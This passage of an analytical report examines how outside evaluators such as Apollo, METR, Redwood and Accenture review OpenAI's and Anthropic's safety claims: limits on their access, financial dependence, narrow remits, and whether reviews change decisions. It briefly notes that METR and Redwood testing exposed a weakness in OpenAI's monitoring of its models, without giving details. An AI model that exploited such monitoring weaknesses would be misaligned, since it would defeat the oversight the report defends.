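Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that assessors can talk freely only to approved employees and have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report.

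These limits matter because the late-May warning at OpenAI apparently never reached the people who needed it. An assessor who could search internal messages might find such a warning, but one who must first name the relevant employee would need to know whom to ask. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

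Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right if the pledge meant employee-level access, as Anthropic's did. The programme may still satisfy the White House accord OpenAI signed in September, which called only for independent assessment.

At both companies, the pledges have so far produced better access and promises of published reports. It is too early to say whether they will change any decisions.

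### Money, choice and narrow remits

An evaluator who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

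METR is in a stronger position, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs developers to give it access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners. A statutory audit could remove that choice, but California's law does not require one.

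A narrow scope is a problem even when the reviewer is honest and well funded. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reviewer asked only about automated research had no reason to look for the contractor platforms that were running without biological filters.

### Whether independent review prevents premature closure

Questions from outside reviewers have led developers to correct particular claims, and testing by METR and Redwood exposed a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. But no case here shows a reviewer stopping a premature clearance. When Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August 2026, it cited the missing filters and the incidents in hacking tests, not an outside review.

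A reviewer's agreement with the developer doesn't mean that the review failed. If the risk from Opus 4 was very low, a good reviewer should have agreed. There are also few cases, and they are unrepresentative because they involve developers that published their reasoning or invited outside reviewers. A developer that routinely closes flags too early is probably less likely to do either.

Developers would provide better evidence of a review's effect if they recorded their conclusion and intended action before the reviewer started. METR already publishes separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports, so readers can see which objections the company answered. If developers also published their original and revised decisions about releasing a model or restarting training, readers could count how often a review changed what the developer did.
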